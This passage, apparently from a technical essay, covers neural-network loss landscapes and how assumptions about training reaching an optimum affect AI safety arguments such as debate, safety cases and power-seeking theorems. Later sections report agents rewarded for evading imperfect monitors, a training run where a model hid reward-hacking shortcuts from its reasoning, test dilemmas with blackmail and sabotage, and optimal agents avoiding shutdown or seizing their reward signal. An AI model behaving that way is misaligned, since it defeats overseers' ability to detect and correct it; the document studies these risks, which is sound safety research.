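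Separately trained networks can also be connected. Garipov and colleagues trained a 164-layer image classifier from different random starts. The loss rises along the straight line between two of the solutions but stays nearly constant along a curved path that the researchers found. These experiments cover only a few lines and paths on a surface with millions of dimensions, so they can't rule out bad minima elsewhere.

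### When the loss settles but the weights keep moving

*Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presented early evidence that when the loss stops falling, the weights may be moving a long way through flat regions rather than resting at a critical point. *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) later measured the gradient over the whole training set in larger networks.

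In one experiment, ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, was trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data), with the step size cut by a factor of ten every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the size of the gradient stayed roughly the same. The gradient did not shrink over 300 epochs with a constant step size either, although the loss made no clear progress after about epoch 50. The effect was even stronger in Transformer-XL, a language model. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, the gradient went to zero.

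Steps that are too large for the curvature can cause this. On the loss ½Lx², gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηL, so it overshoots by more each time if η is above 2/L. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with the function

100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂,

for which the limit is 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent settles at a minimum. With 0.04, it keeps jumping among a few points. The average loss over many steps becomes constant, but the gradient never reaches zero, because the weights would stop moving if it did.

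The weights of a real network could still be circling a minimum that smaller steps would reach. But the theorems are about critical points, which such a run never reaches. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the time-averaged loss changes less and less. Their theorem applies under weak conditions but does not bound how low the loss gets.

### Slopes that look like minima

A run can also seem to have reached a flat minimum while its loss is still slowly falling. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found long channels in which the loss keeps falling as some weights grow without limit.

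Two neurons create such a channel when their incoming weights become almost equal and their output weights grow with opposite signs. In the simplest case, the two together compute

(a/2ε)·[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)],

where σ is a smooth activation, w is the average of their incoming weights, and Δ is the direction in which they differ. As ε shrinks, this approaches a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x), where σ′ is the slope of the activation. The pair then computes something that neither neuron could compute alone, a linear function of the input multiplied by a gate that opens and closes.

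With a = 1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the output weights from ±5 to ±50. The remaining possible reduction in loss is proportional to ε², so it falls by a factor of 100. The slope along the channel is proportional to ε³ and falls by a factor of 1,000, which is why the channel is easy to mistake for a flat minimum.

Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 small networks on regression problems, most with a single hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons. They counted a run as being in a channel if it met three conditions:

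- its weights had a norm above 1,000
- two neurons had nearly parallel incoming weights
- more than 90% of each update lay along the channel

A substantial share of runs qualified, especially when the target function was rough. The qualifying runs had similar losses to runs that ended at ordinary minima.

Gradient descent with finite steps stops making progress near the entrance. The curvature across the channel grows in proportion to 1/ε², and the steps become unstable once it exceeds 2/η. Making the step size η 100 times smaller lets the output weights grow only about ten times larger. Weight decay also stops movement along the channel.

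Some of the convergence proofs do not cover paths to infinity, and these experiments show that ordinary training of small networks does follow them. These paths are not necessarily harmful. In one example with four weights, the loss approaches its lowest value only toward the infinite end of a channel, so no finite setting of the weights is a global minimum. Martinelli and colleagues expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet measured how common they are.

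The same study found true flat minima caused by duplicated neurons. In small networks without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended at one. With biases, these minima almost disappeared.

### What researchers have measured in language models

Most work on the loss surfaces of language models describes the region around the path of training. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of 93 million and 170 million weights on educational web text. After the first update the surface was very sharp, with large Hessian eigenvalues, but it soon flattened. This helps explain why developers start with small steps and gradually increase them. Later in training, small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones.

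*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a different order. The loss surface sharpened until the loss began to fall more slowly, between about 4,000 and 8,000 steps, and then flattened. The two studies do not necessarily disagree, because this one measured the surface along the direction of the weight updates, while Zhou and colleagues used random directions and the Hessian.

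Neither study measures the distance to the global minimum. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that the weights late in training are close to "some global minimum", but they do not test this in their experiments.

Plateaus in the loss have a clearer explanation, at least in simplified models. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies a transformer that must predict each symbol from the n − 1 symbols before it. Weights that make the transformer use only some of those symbols are nearly critical points, so training slows down after the transformer learns a simpler rule and before it learns a more complex one. The proof assumes infinitely long sequences and uses the average loss over all possible data.

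Theorems that rule out bad minima in transformers need stronger assumptions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a result by Kim and Suzuki that one part of a transformer has a benign loss landscape. Kim and Suzuki assume that the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, converge rapidly, and they analyze the loss over the other weights in an infinite-dimensional limit.

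The survey also covers the "river valley" hypothesis, in which the loss surface is a steep valley with a gently sloping river at the bottom. Large steps make the weights bounce between the valley walls as they move downstream, and reducing the step size at the end lets them drop to the river. This would explain why the loss falls quickly at the end of many runs. But a point on the river is not a minimum if the river still slopes downwards there.

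### More tokens than weights

Language models are even further from the width that the theorems for wide networks require, because each token (a word or part of a word) is a separate example to predict from the tokens before it. Zhou and colleagues use the architecture of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model, and train on 50 to 1,000 tokens per weight. At the lower end, a model with 170 million weights sees

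170 million × 50 = 8.5 billion tokens.

No layer can have more neurons than the network has weights, so even an extremely wide version of this model would have at least 50 times too few neurons.

The model also couldn't memorise random labels the way the image classifiers did. If each weight takes 16 bits, the model holds about 2.7 billion bits, or 0.32 bits per token, but a random yes/no label takes one bit. At 1,000 tokens per weight, that capacity falls to 0.016 bits per token. The small Inception network has about 33 weights for every image, or more than 500 bits.

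A larger model has the same problem if its developers increase the training text in proportion. Real text is much more predictable than random labels, so the calculation does not establish how low the loss could go. But researchers cannot identify a global minimum by checking that the loss is near zero, as they could for image classifiers.

### Five assumptions that language models break

| Assumption | Practice in large language models | Consequence |
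|---|---|---|
| Some layer has about as many neurons as there are examples | Many more tokens than weights | Theorems that rule out bad valleys or guarantee zero loss do not apply |
| Squared error | Cross-entropy | Proofs for narrow linear networks fail, and a minimum may not exist |
| Repeated steps on the full training set | Small batches and roughly one pass through the text | Training follows a noisy estimate of the loss on new text |
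| Fixed examples and labels | Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | The training data change with the weights |
| Training continues until it converges | Training stops when the compute budget runs out | The final weights need not be near a critical point |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. Like the logistic loss, it has no minimum at finite weights on data that a network can classify perfectly. This matters less for language models, because they can't fit every token. If a phrase is followed by one word three times in the training data and by another word once, the best prediction gives the first word a probability of ¾, which needs only finite outputs.

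When training makes only one pass through the data, every batch is new, so training follows the population loss instead of the loss on a fixed list of examples. The results on student and teacher networks are closer to this situation because they also average over unlimited data. Spurious minima are common in those networks.

**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage the model produces answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability of a correct answer to p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If training shows the model the correct answer, the loss −log p has a slope of −(1 − p), which is close to −1 when p is tiny. If the model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its average reward is p, with a slope of p(1 − p), which is about one millionth when p is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 answers then has only a 1% chance of containing a correct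 one. Training can therefore stall even though the average reward has no local optimum.

Unless developers change the tasks or the reward during training, the average reward is a fixed function of the weights, and one could study its landscape. But the theorems about training loss do not cover it, because it is not an average over a fixed set of examples.

Even if every local minimum were global, a training run that stops when its compute budget runs out might not reach one, because the loss may still be falling.

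Real training runs reliably reach a low loss, but this isn't evidence that they reach the lowest possible loss. Most of Safran and Shamir's larger student networks ended near spurious minima where the loss was low. Safran and Shamir could tell that these minima were spurious only because they knew the student could match the teacher exactly. Nobody knows the lowest loss that a given large language model could reach on its training text.

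## Would a model at the global minimum be safe?

A model that reached the lowest possible training loss could still behave badly. Many settings of the weights usually share that loss, and the resulting models can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. The loss may also reward the wrong behaviour, in which case lowering it further can make the model worse.

### Infinitely many ways to fit two points

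Take a network with two hidden ReLUs,

f(x) = a·max(0, x) + c·max(0, x − 1),

and train a and c on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). When a = 1, the network fits both points exactly whatever c is, so every such setting is a global minimum. But at x = 10 the output is 10 + 9c, which is 10 if c = 0, 1 if c = −1 and 910 if c = 100.

Training never changes c, because the second neuron outputs zero at both training points and so the slope of the loss with respect to c is always zero. If c is initially drawn from a standard normal distribution, the trained network's output at x = 10 is negative in about 13% of runs. Testing the network on new examples between 0 and 1 would not reveal this, because the second neuron is inactive there too. An extra training example at x = 2 would determine c, but adding a third neuron, max(0, x − 2), would leave the outputs beyond 2 undetermined again.

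Wide networks have the same freedom on a larger scale, because n hidden ReLUs can fit any labels on n distinct inputs. With 1,000 training examples and 1,010 hidden neurons, we can choose any outputs for ten new inputs, and some global minimum produces exactly those outputs.

*The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that the global minima typically form a large continuous set. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation typically removes one dimension, so with m weights and n examples, where m is larger than n, m − n dimensions remain. The theorem assumes a smooth activation, so it does not cover ordinary ReLUs, and it may require an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The set can be empty, but not if the activation is a suitably smoothed ReLU and the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are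 examples.

The 512-neuron network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has about 1.2 million weights. Fitting its ten outputs exactly for each of the 50,000 training images means satisfying 500,000 equations. If a smoothed version of the network could satisfy them all, its global minima would typically form a set with about 700,000 dimensions.

This counts settings of the weights, and different settings can produce the same behaviour. In the network with output abx, for instance, every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function. Experiments are needed to find out how much behaviour varies among the minima that training can reach.

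### Global minima that predict badly

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, led stochastic gradient descent to networks that fit the training data perfectly but do poorly on new images. They first trained image classifiers on altered copies of the training images with random labels. Then they continued from those weights with the original images and the true labels. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the final networks labelled practically every training image correctly, but their accuracy on test images varied widely:

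| Training on the true labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped images) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Both networks in the first row misclassify no training images, so their training error is the lowest possible, although cross-entropy can only approach its lowest value on data that can be classified perfectly. After training on random labels, plain gradient descent moved the weights by only 21% of their final length before it fitted the true labels, compared with 95% from a random start. It stopped at a bad solution because there was one close to where it started.

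Nobody would start training this way by accident, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often bad minima occur in practice. It does prove that networks that fit the training data perfectly can differ greatly in accuracy on new images. Of the remedies in the table, weight decay and data augmentation change the loss, and therefore its global minima, whereas momentum changes only the path that training takes.

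### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Changing only the random seed used in training can change how a network behaves. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

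A larger classifier, first trained on about 300 million other images, was more accurate but had the same problem. Across 30 copies, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on standard images and 1.9 points on very low-contrast images.

The differences can matter to the people a system is used on. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then trained each copy 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for other professions, and compared the ratings with the share of women employed in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than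 others.

D'Amour and colleagues did not establish that any of these networks was at a global minimum, so incomplete training could be to blame. Their epidemic model rules out that explanation in a simpler setting. It has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all we can learn from the early case counts. The settings β = 0.2, D = 10 and β = 0.6, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But with the first setting about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5%.

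### Which minimum training prefers

Bad minima would matter little if training reliably avoided them. Researchers call a training method's tendency to end at some minima rather than others its implicit bias, and this bias often helps avoid bad ones. The networks that can memorise random labels usually predict new images well when they start from random weights and train on true labels, although the training loss does not require this.

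The simplest proof is for models that are linear in their trainable weights, such as a network whose hidden layer stays fixed. Let h(x) be the list of hidden outputs and θ the output weights, so that f(x) = θ·h(x). For squared error, the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors h(x_i) for the training inputs x_i. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0, the weights therefore remain a combination of those vectors. With small enough steps, it converges to an exact fit θ if one exists. Any other exact fit has the form θ + v, where v·h(x_i) = 0 for every training input. Since v is perpendicular to θ, θ + v is longer, so gradient descent ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly.

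In the two-point example, that vector is a = 1, c = 0, and the network outputs 10 at x = 10. Whether this is correct depends on what the data describe. Suppose x is the dose of a drug and y is the response. The correct output is 10 if the response keeps rising in proportion to the dose, but 1 if it levels off at a dose of 1. Both possibilities fit the same two training points, so a training method with any fixed bias makes the same prediction in both cases and is wrong in at least one. A guarantee about x = 10 therefore needs an assumption about how the drug works, which no theorem about optimisation can supply.

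The shortest exact fit can also be fragile. D'Amour and colleagues analysed very wide networks with random, fixed hidden weights and trained output weights. Two such networks with different hidden weights have almost the same error on ordinary inputs, but adding a certain small shift to every input roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other. Such a shift exists for either network. The bias towards short weight vectors selects one solution for each set of hidden weights, but that solution can still have a weakness that depends on those weights.

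For classification, Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves the direction of its weights toward the one with the largest margin. This means that the boundary approaches the position farthest from the nearest training example. The margin is measured from the training examples, and a new input may lie far from all of them.

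Some theorems do bound the number of errors on new examples. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) does so for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, on data that a linear classifier could separate. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem does so for networks of modest width. Both assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. They would not cover pixelated photographs if the training images were sharp, or a language model that starts operating software after safety training only on conversations.

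### When better optimisation makes things worse

If the loss or reward is wrong, a stronger preference for solutions that score well on it does not help. This is easiest to see when training uses a monitor to punish bad behaviour. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an AI agent that is rewarded for completing its mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

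Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 2. An agent that follows the rule succeeds 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.6. An agent that breaks the rule succeeds 90% of the time, and the monitor catches it with probability q, so its average reward is

0.9 − 2q.

Breaking the rule earns more reward than obeying it whenever the monitor catches fewer than 15% of violations. If the monitor catches 25%, the average reward for breaking the rule is 0.4, and obeying is better. But if further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor, so that only 5% of violations are caught, the average rises to 0.8 and breaking the rule is better. A moderately optimised agent may therefore obey, while the best possible agent for this reward breaks the rule and hides it. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the threshold to 3%, but a penalty of any size has no effect on an agent that the monitor never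 catches.

Baum argues from incentives and does not measure how often real training produces such agents. A related problem arises when a penalty for reward hacks, or shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended, also covers a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives a small piece of evidence by estimating the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

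During that run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

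In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though the evidence comes from only two runs.

More training does not always lead to more cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can improve the reward as well as train models to maximise it. But these comparisons count only the cheating that testers detect, and in Google's run cheating became harder to detect while the behaviour did not improve.

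### Training on cases that resemble the test

Safety training can have both problems at once, because a test of good behaviour covers only some situations and becomes a poor measure once developers train on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this in Anthropic's Claude models. The test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

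Kutasov and colleagues generated similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of it. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the underlying misbehaviour.

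A very different data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the test result that had taken about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. Two models can therefore get nearly the same test score and behave differently elsewhere, much as the networks with different values of c behave differently beyond x = 1.

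Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. This may be a further similarity to c, which keeps its starting value in the two-point example because no training example affects it. In support of their explanation, they found that the model's behaviour in the dilemmas changed when they added documents to its training text. These were documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and stories about well-behaved AIs. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

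Training against a test sometimes carries over to other situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that improve several safety benchmarks at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits over several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers already know how to measure these failures, so the result is less reassuring about failures that have no benchmark.

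Better data would not fix a faulty reward either. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to take shortcuts in training environments that encourage them.

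## Which safety arguments assume that training finds an optimum?

Some AI safety arguments draw conclusions about how an optimal system would behave, then apply them to the systems people actually train. If training stops short of the optimum, those conclusions may not hold. This is a problem for a proposal to supervise very capable systems through debate and for a well-known warning that AI agents will seek power. Other arguments assume that training cannot find the optimum and conclude that human-level AI or safe AI is out of reach.

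### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and training rewards the one that a human judge picks as the winner. The debaters keep splitting the question until they reach a claim simple enough to judge directly. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play optimally, the judge can get correct answers to problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone.

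This theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the result can change when they have less. Suppose a debater claims that a number x is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the claim is false. But the dishonest one can split the numbers below x into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. To show which of these claims is wrong, the opponent would have to factor x, which nobody knows how to do quickly. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, which gives up much of the efficiency of debate.

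*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer protocol in which a prover still breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then earns reward by pointing out probabilities that are too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can give each a 1/q chance of being false. The prover has no good way to challenge these estimates, so hiding the flaw earns it very little.

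The guarantee covers stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if giving every subclaim a chance of at most ε of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. Suppose the debate has d levels and each player's payoff is within α of the best it could get, where

α < ε/ρ^(d+1).

The theorem then guarantees that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. It also requires that, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, some available prover can answer every subclaim and give a stable argument.

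These conditions are strict. Suppose ρ = 4 and each claim splits into ten subclaims over five levels, giving 100,000 claims at the bottom. Guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers then requires both players to come within about 0.0000024 of their best payoffs, in a game where the last round alone can have a payoff of 1. The estimator must also come this close against every strategy the prover could have adopted, including those that never appeared in training.

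Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. In the example, an honest prover can earn at least 1/4096, whereas a good enough estimator can limit a prover that is right half the time to about half that payoff. The payoff is a test of the prover only if the estimator is close to optimal, because a prover may earn a high payoff with wrong answers if the estimator is badly trained. The payoff is also hard to measure. If payoffs vary by about 1 from debate to debate, it takes about 17 million debates to reduce the statistical error to 1/4096.

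The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs only a limited number of calls to the prover. However, the bound on the estimator's size includes the factor 2^(3q)/η², where η is the error allowed in the payoff, and this factor is about 2 × 10^20 in the example. A trained estimator might be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

### What a safety case would need from training

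A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an argument would require for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The part about training has three premises:

- An efficient pair of debaters exists at an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
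- Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
- That local equilibrium is also approximately global.

A proof could establish the first premise. For the second, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look reasonable. This is weak evidence, because the loss can level off while the weights are still moving and the gradient is still large.

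The third premise resembles the claim that every local minimum is global, but the theorems about training loss do not cover it, because debate has two players with opposite goals. Even if neither player's own problem has a spurious local optimum, training may not reach the equilibrium. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. Each player's problem is linear, so it has no spurious local optimum, and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. But if both players follow their gradients simultaneously with step size η, each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², and they spiral away from the equilibrium until x or y reaches a limit.

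Buhl and colleagues note that equilibria are easy to compute for games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is not such a game. They say they have no good evidence that stochastic gradient descent won't get stuck at a local minimum. They think a bigger risk is that models might avoid trying strategies that would earn high reward, but they call this judgement "mostly a hunch".

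The argument allows for some failure, assuming an error rate of at most ε and restricting the system to settings where a few bad actions cannot do serious harm. In the main example, an agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. Debate continues during deployment, and regular retraining keeps the error rate from drifting. If serious sabotage takes Z bad actions, the developer has to show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

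For instance, an agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% makes ten errors on average. If Z is 30 and errors are independent, the chance of making that many is less than one in a million. At an error rate of 3%, the average is 30. The safety case can therefore tolerate a shortfall in training only if someone can bound the resulting error rate, which they can't do just from knowing that a training run got stuck at an unknown distance from equilibrium. The errors must also be spread across runs, because an average of 1% over 100 runs would allow one run to consist entirely of errors.

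Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. After they wrote their sketch, a July 2026 revision of the debate theorem corrected an error in the definition of stability, but the developer must still find a training method that converges to the right kind of equilibrium. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, arguing that they mostly justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their sketch to find out which evidence is missing before anyone relies on the argument.

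### Warnings about optimal agents

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and co-authors, is a mathematical argument that agents tend to keep their options open whatever their goals. It defines the power of a situation roughly as the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions.

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second lets the agent choose among three. Each of the four outcomes has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best outcome is behind the second door with probability ¾, so an optimal agent picks that door for ¾ of the reward functions. The agent's power, meaning the average of the highest reward it can reach, is ¾ behind the second door and ½ behind the first. An agent that has been switched off has few outcomes left, so the same reasoning suggests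 that most goals give an optimal agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

Even optimal agents only tend to seek power. In a small example in an appendix, an action that leads to a situation with power ¾ is optimal less often than one that leads to a situation with power ⅔.

The argument also weakens gradually as optimisation gets worse. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies whose value is within some ε of the best. With the two doors, such an agent must take the second door only if its best outcome beats the first door's by more than ε, and otherwise it may be free to take either:

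| Allowed shortfall ε | Must take the second door | Must take the first door | May take either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 16% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 45% | 6% | 49% |

At ε = 0.1, the agent must still take the second door under most reward functions. At ε = 0.3, this is no longer true, and the agent's behaviour depends on how training fell short of the optimum. An agent with a shortfall this large might still take the second door every time, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

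In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in the process that provides its reward. The agent's experience is consistent both with reward depending on the state of the world and with reward depending on the signal it receives. An agent that plans well under uncertainty would have reason to find out which is true, and then to take control of the signal. Their argument assumes that the agent plans effectively to maximise future reward, but not that its plans are exactly optimal.

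Turner disputed that assumption in an essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that training on reward need not produce such an agent. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, an agent that takes action a and receives reward R has its weights changed by

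ηR∇log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability the agent gave to that action and η is the step size. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the action, but nothing in the formula makes the agent represent reward or want it. If the agent has only ever earned reward by completing tasks, an agent that pursues tasks and one that pursues reward do equally well in training. An action the agent never tries receives no direct reinforcement, however much reward it would have brought. A policy that maximised average reward over all possible actions would use that action, so Turner's objection depends on training falling short of the optimum.

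In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods of this kind, which do not plan ahead using a model of the environment. Critics reply that even these methods can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward, and that other systems plan explicitly. They are correct, but this doesn't restore the original premise, because the fact that a network could learn to pursue reward is no reason to assume that a particular network has. Turner's objection also doesn't rule out cheating on tasks, because training can reinforce a shortcut whether or not the agent pursues reward.

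Doubts about optimisation weaken both the case for debate and the warnings about power-seeking. Someone who trusts debate because its equilibria are honest is assuming that training finds those equilibria, so they cannot consistently dismiss power-seeking on the grounds that trained agents are not optimal. The case for debate needs stronger support, however, because a reassurance has to hold for almost every system that developers deploy, while a warning can be worth heeding if it holds for only a few.

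### From hardness to impossibility

Some authors use computational hardness to argue that certain AI systems cannot be built. The most prominent example is *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which presents a theorem that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. The paper concludes that any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately.

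Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns an engineer who can draw unlimited, error-free examples of situations and human responses. The engineer may use any learning method and knows that a suitable program exists. The program only has to choose a human-like response slightly more often than chance. If half of all possible responses are human-like, for example, choosing one 51% of the time could be enough. The learning method is also allowed to fail most of the time. The researchers regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, since real engineers have worse data and higher standards.

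The proof reduces a known hard problem to learning human-like behaviour. In that problem, we receive samples of inputs with yes/no labels and a promise that either some small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. If a fast method could learn human-like behaviour, we could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If one of them beat chance, the first case would hold. Otherwise the second would almost certainly hold. Because this procedure uses randomness, the proof assumes, as is widely believed, that fast randomised methods can't solve NP-hard problems.

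Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof is flawed because it gives the learning method samples from any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns from human behaviour need not work on such data, so there is no contradiction if it fails on the samples from Hirahara's problem. The appendix to the original paper does require a method that works whatever the distribution. That makes the reduction valid, but the theorem is then about learning every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have long known to be infeasible under standard assumptions.

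Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to image recognition instead of human behaviour. The proof uses no property of human behaviour, so it would also "prove" that no method can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which image classifiers do well. It would even rule out learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

This also undermines the claim to a lower bound. Clean data and low standards make the engineer's task easier than the real one, but having to handle arbitrary data can make it much harder. Human behaviour is highly structured (chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance), and a learning method designed for that structure may succeed where a general method fails.

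Repairing the proof would require a precise description of human behaviour and a proof that learning a relevant part of it is hard. Some behaviour is hard to learn but not relevant. For example, people can encrypt a message by hand with a secret random key, and no method can learn to predict the result without the key, but a system can be human-like without predicting it. Guerzhoy does not claim to prove the opposite, that human-like intelligence is learnable.

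It would be a similar mistake to infer from the NP-hardness of training that safe training is impossible. NP-hardness is a worst-case result about finding the best weights for a given network, whereas a developer needs only acceptable weights for one particular task and can choose the network. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) calls alignment logically impossible, but it doesn't rely on the hardness of training alone. It also lists separate barriers to finding, checking, learning and storing an aligned system, which need their own assessment.

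Minimising loss is also a different goal from making a network behave acceptably. If a dataset encodes an NP-hard puzzle, finding the network's best weights may be infeasible. But setting all its output weights to zero is easy, and makes it give the same answer to every input. If that answer is a refusal, the network is harmless but useless. A theorem that safe training is impossible would therefore have to define both safety and usefulness, and prove that no feasible method achieves both on the tasks that matter. Such a theorem might be true for some definitions, but it doesn't follow from the hardness of minimising loss.

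NP-hardness does not limit how capable trained systems become, either. How far a model's loss is above its global minimum is a poor guide to what the model can do. Suppose a small network reaches its lowest possible loss of 0.5, while a larger one gets stuck at 0.3 although its lowest possible loss is 0.1. The larger network is further from its optimum but fits the data better. Developers can also keep improving a model by adding data, neurons or computing power without finding the best weights for any network.

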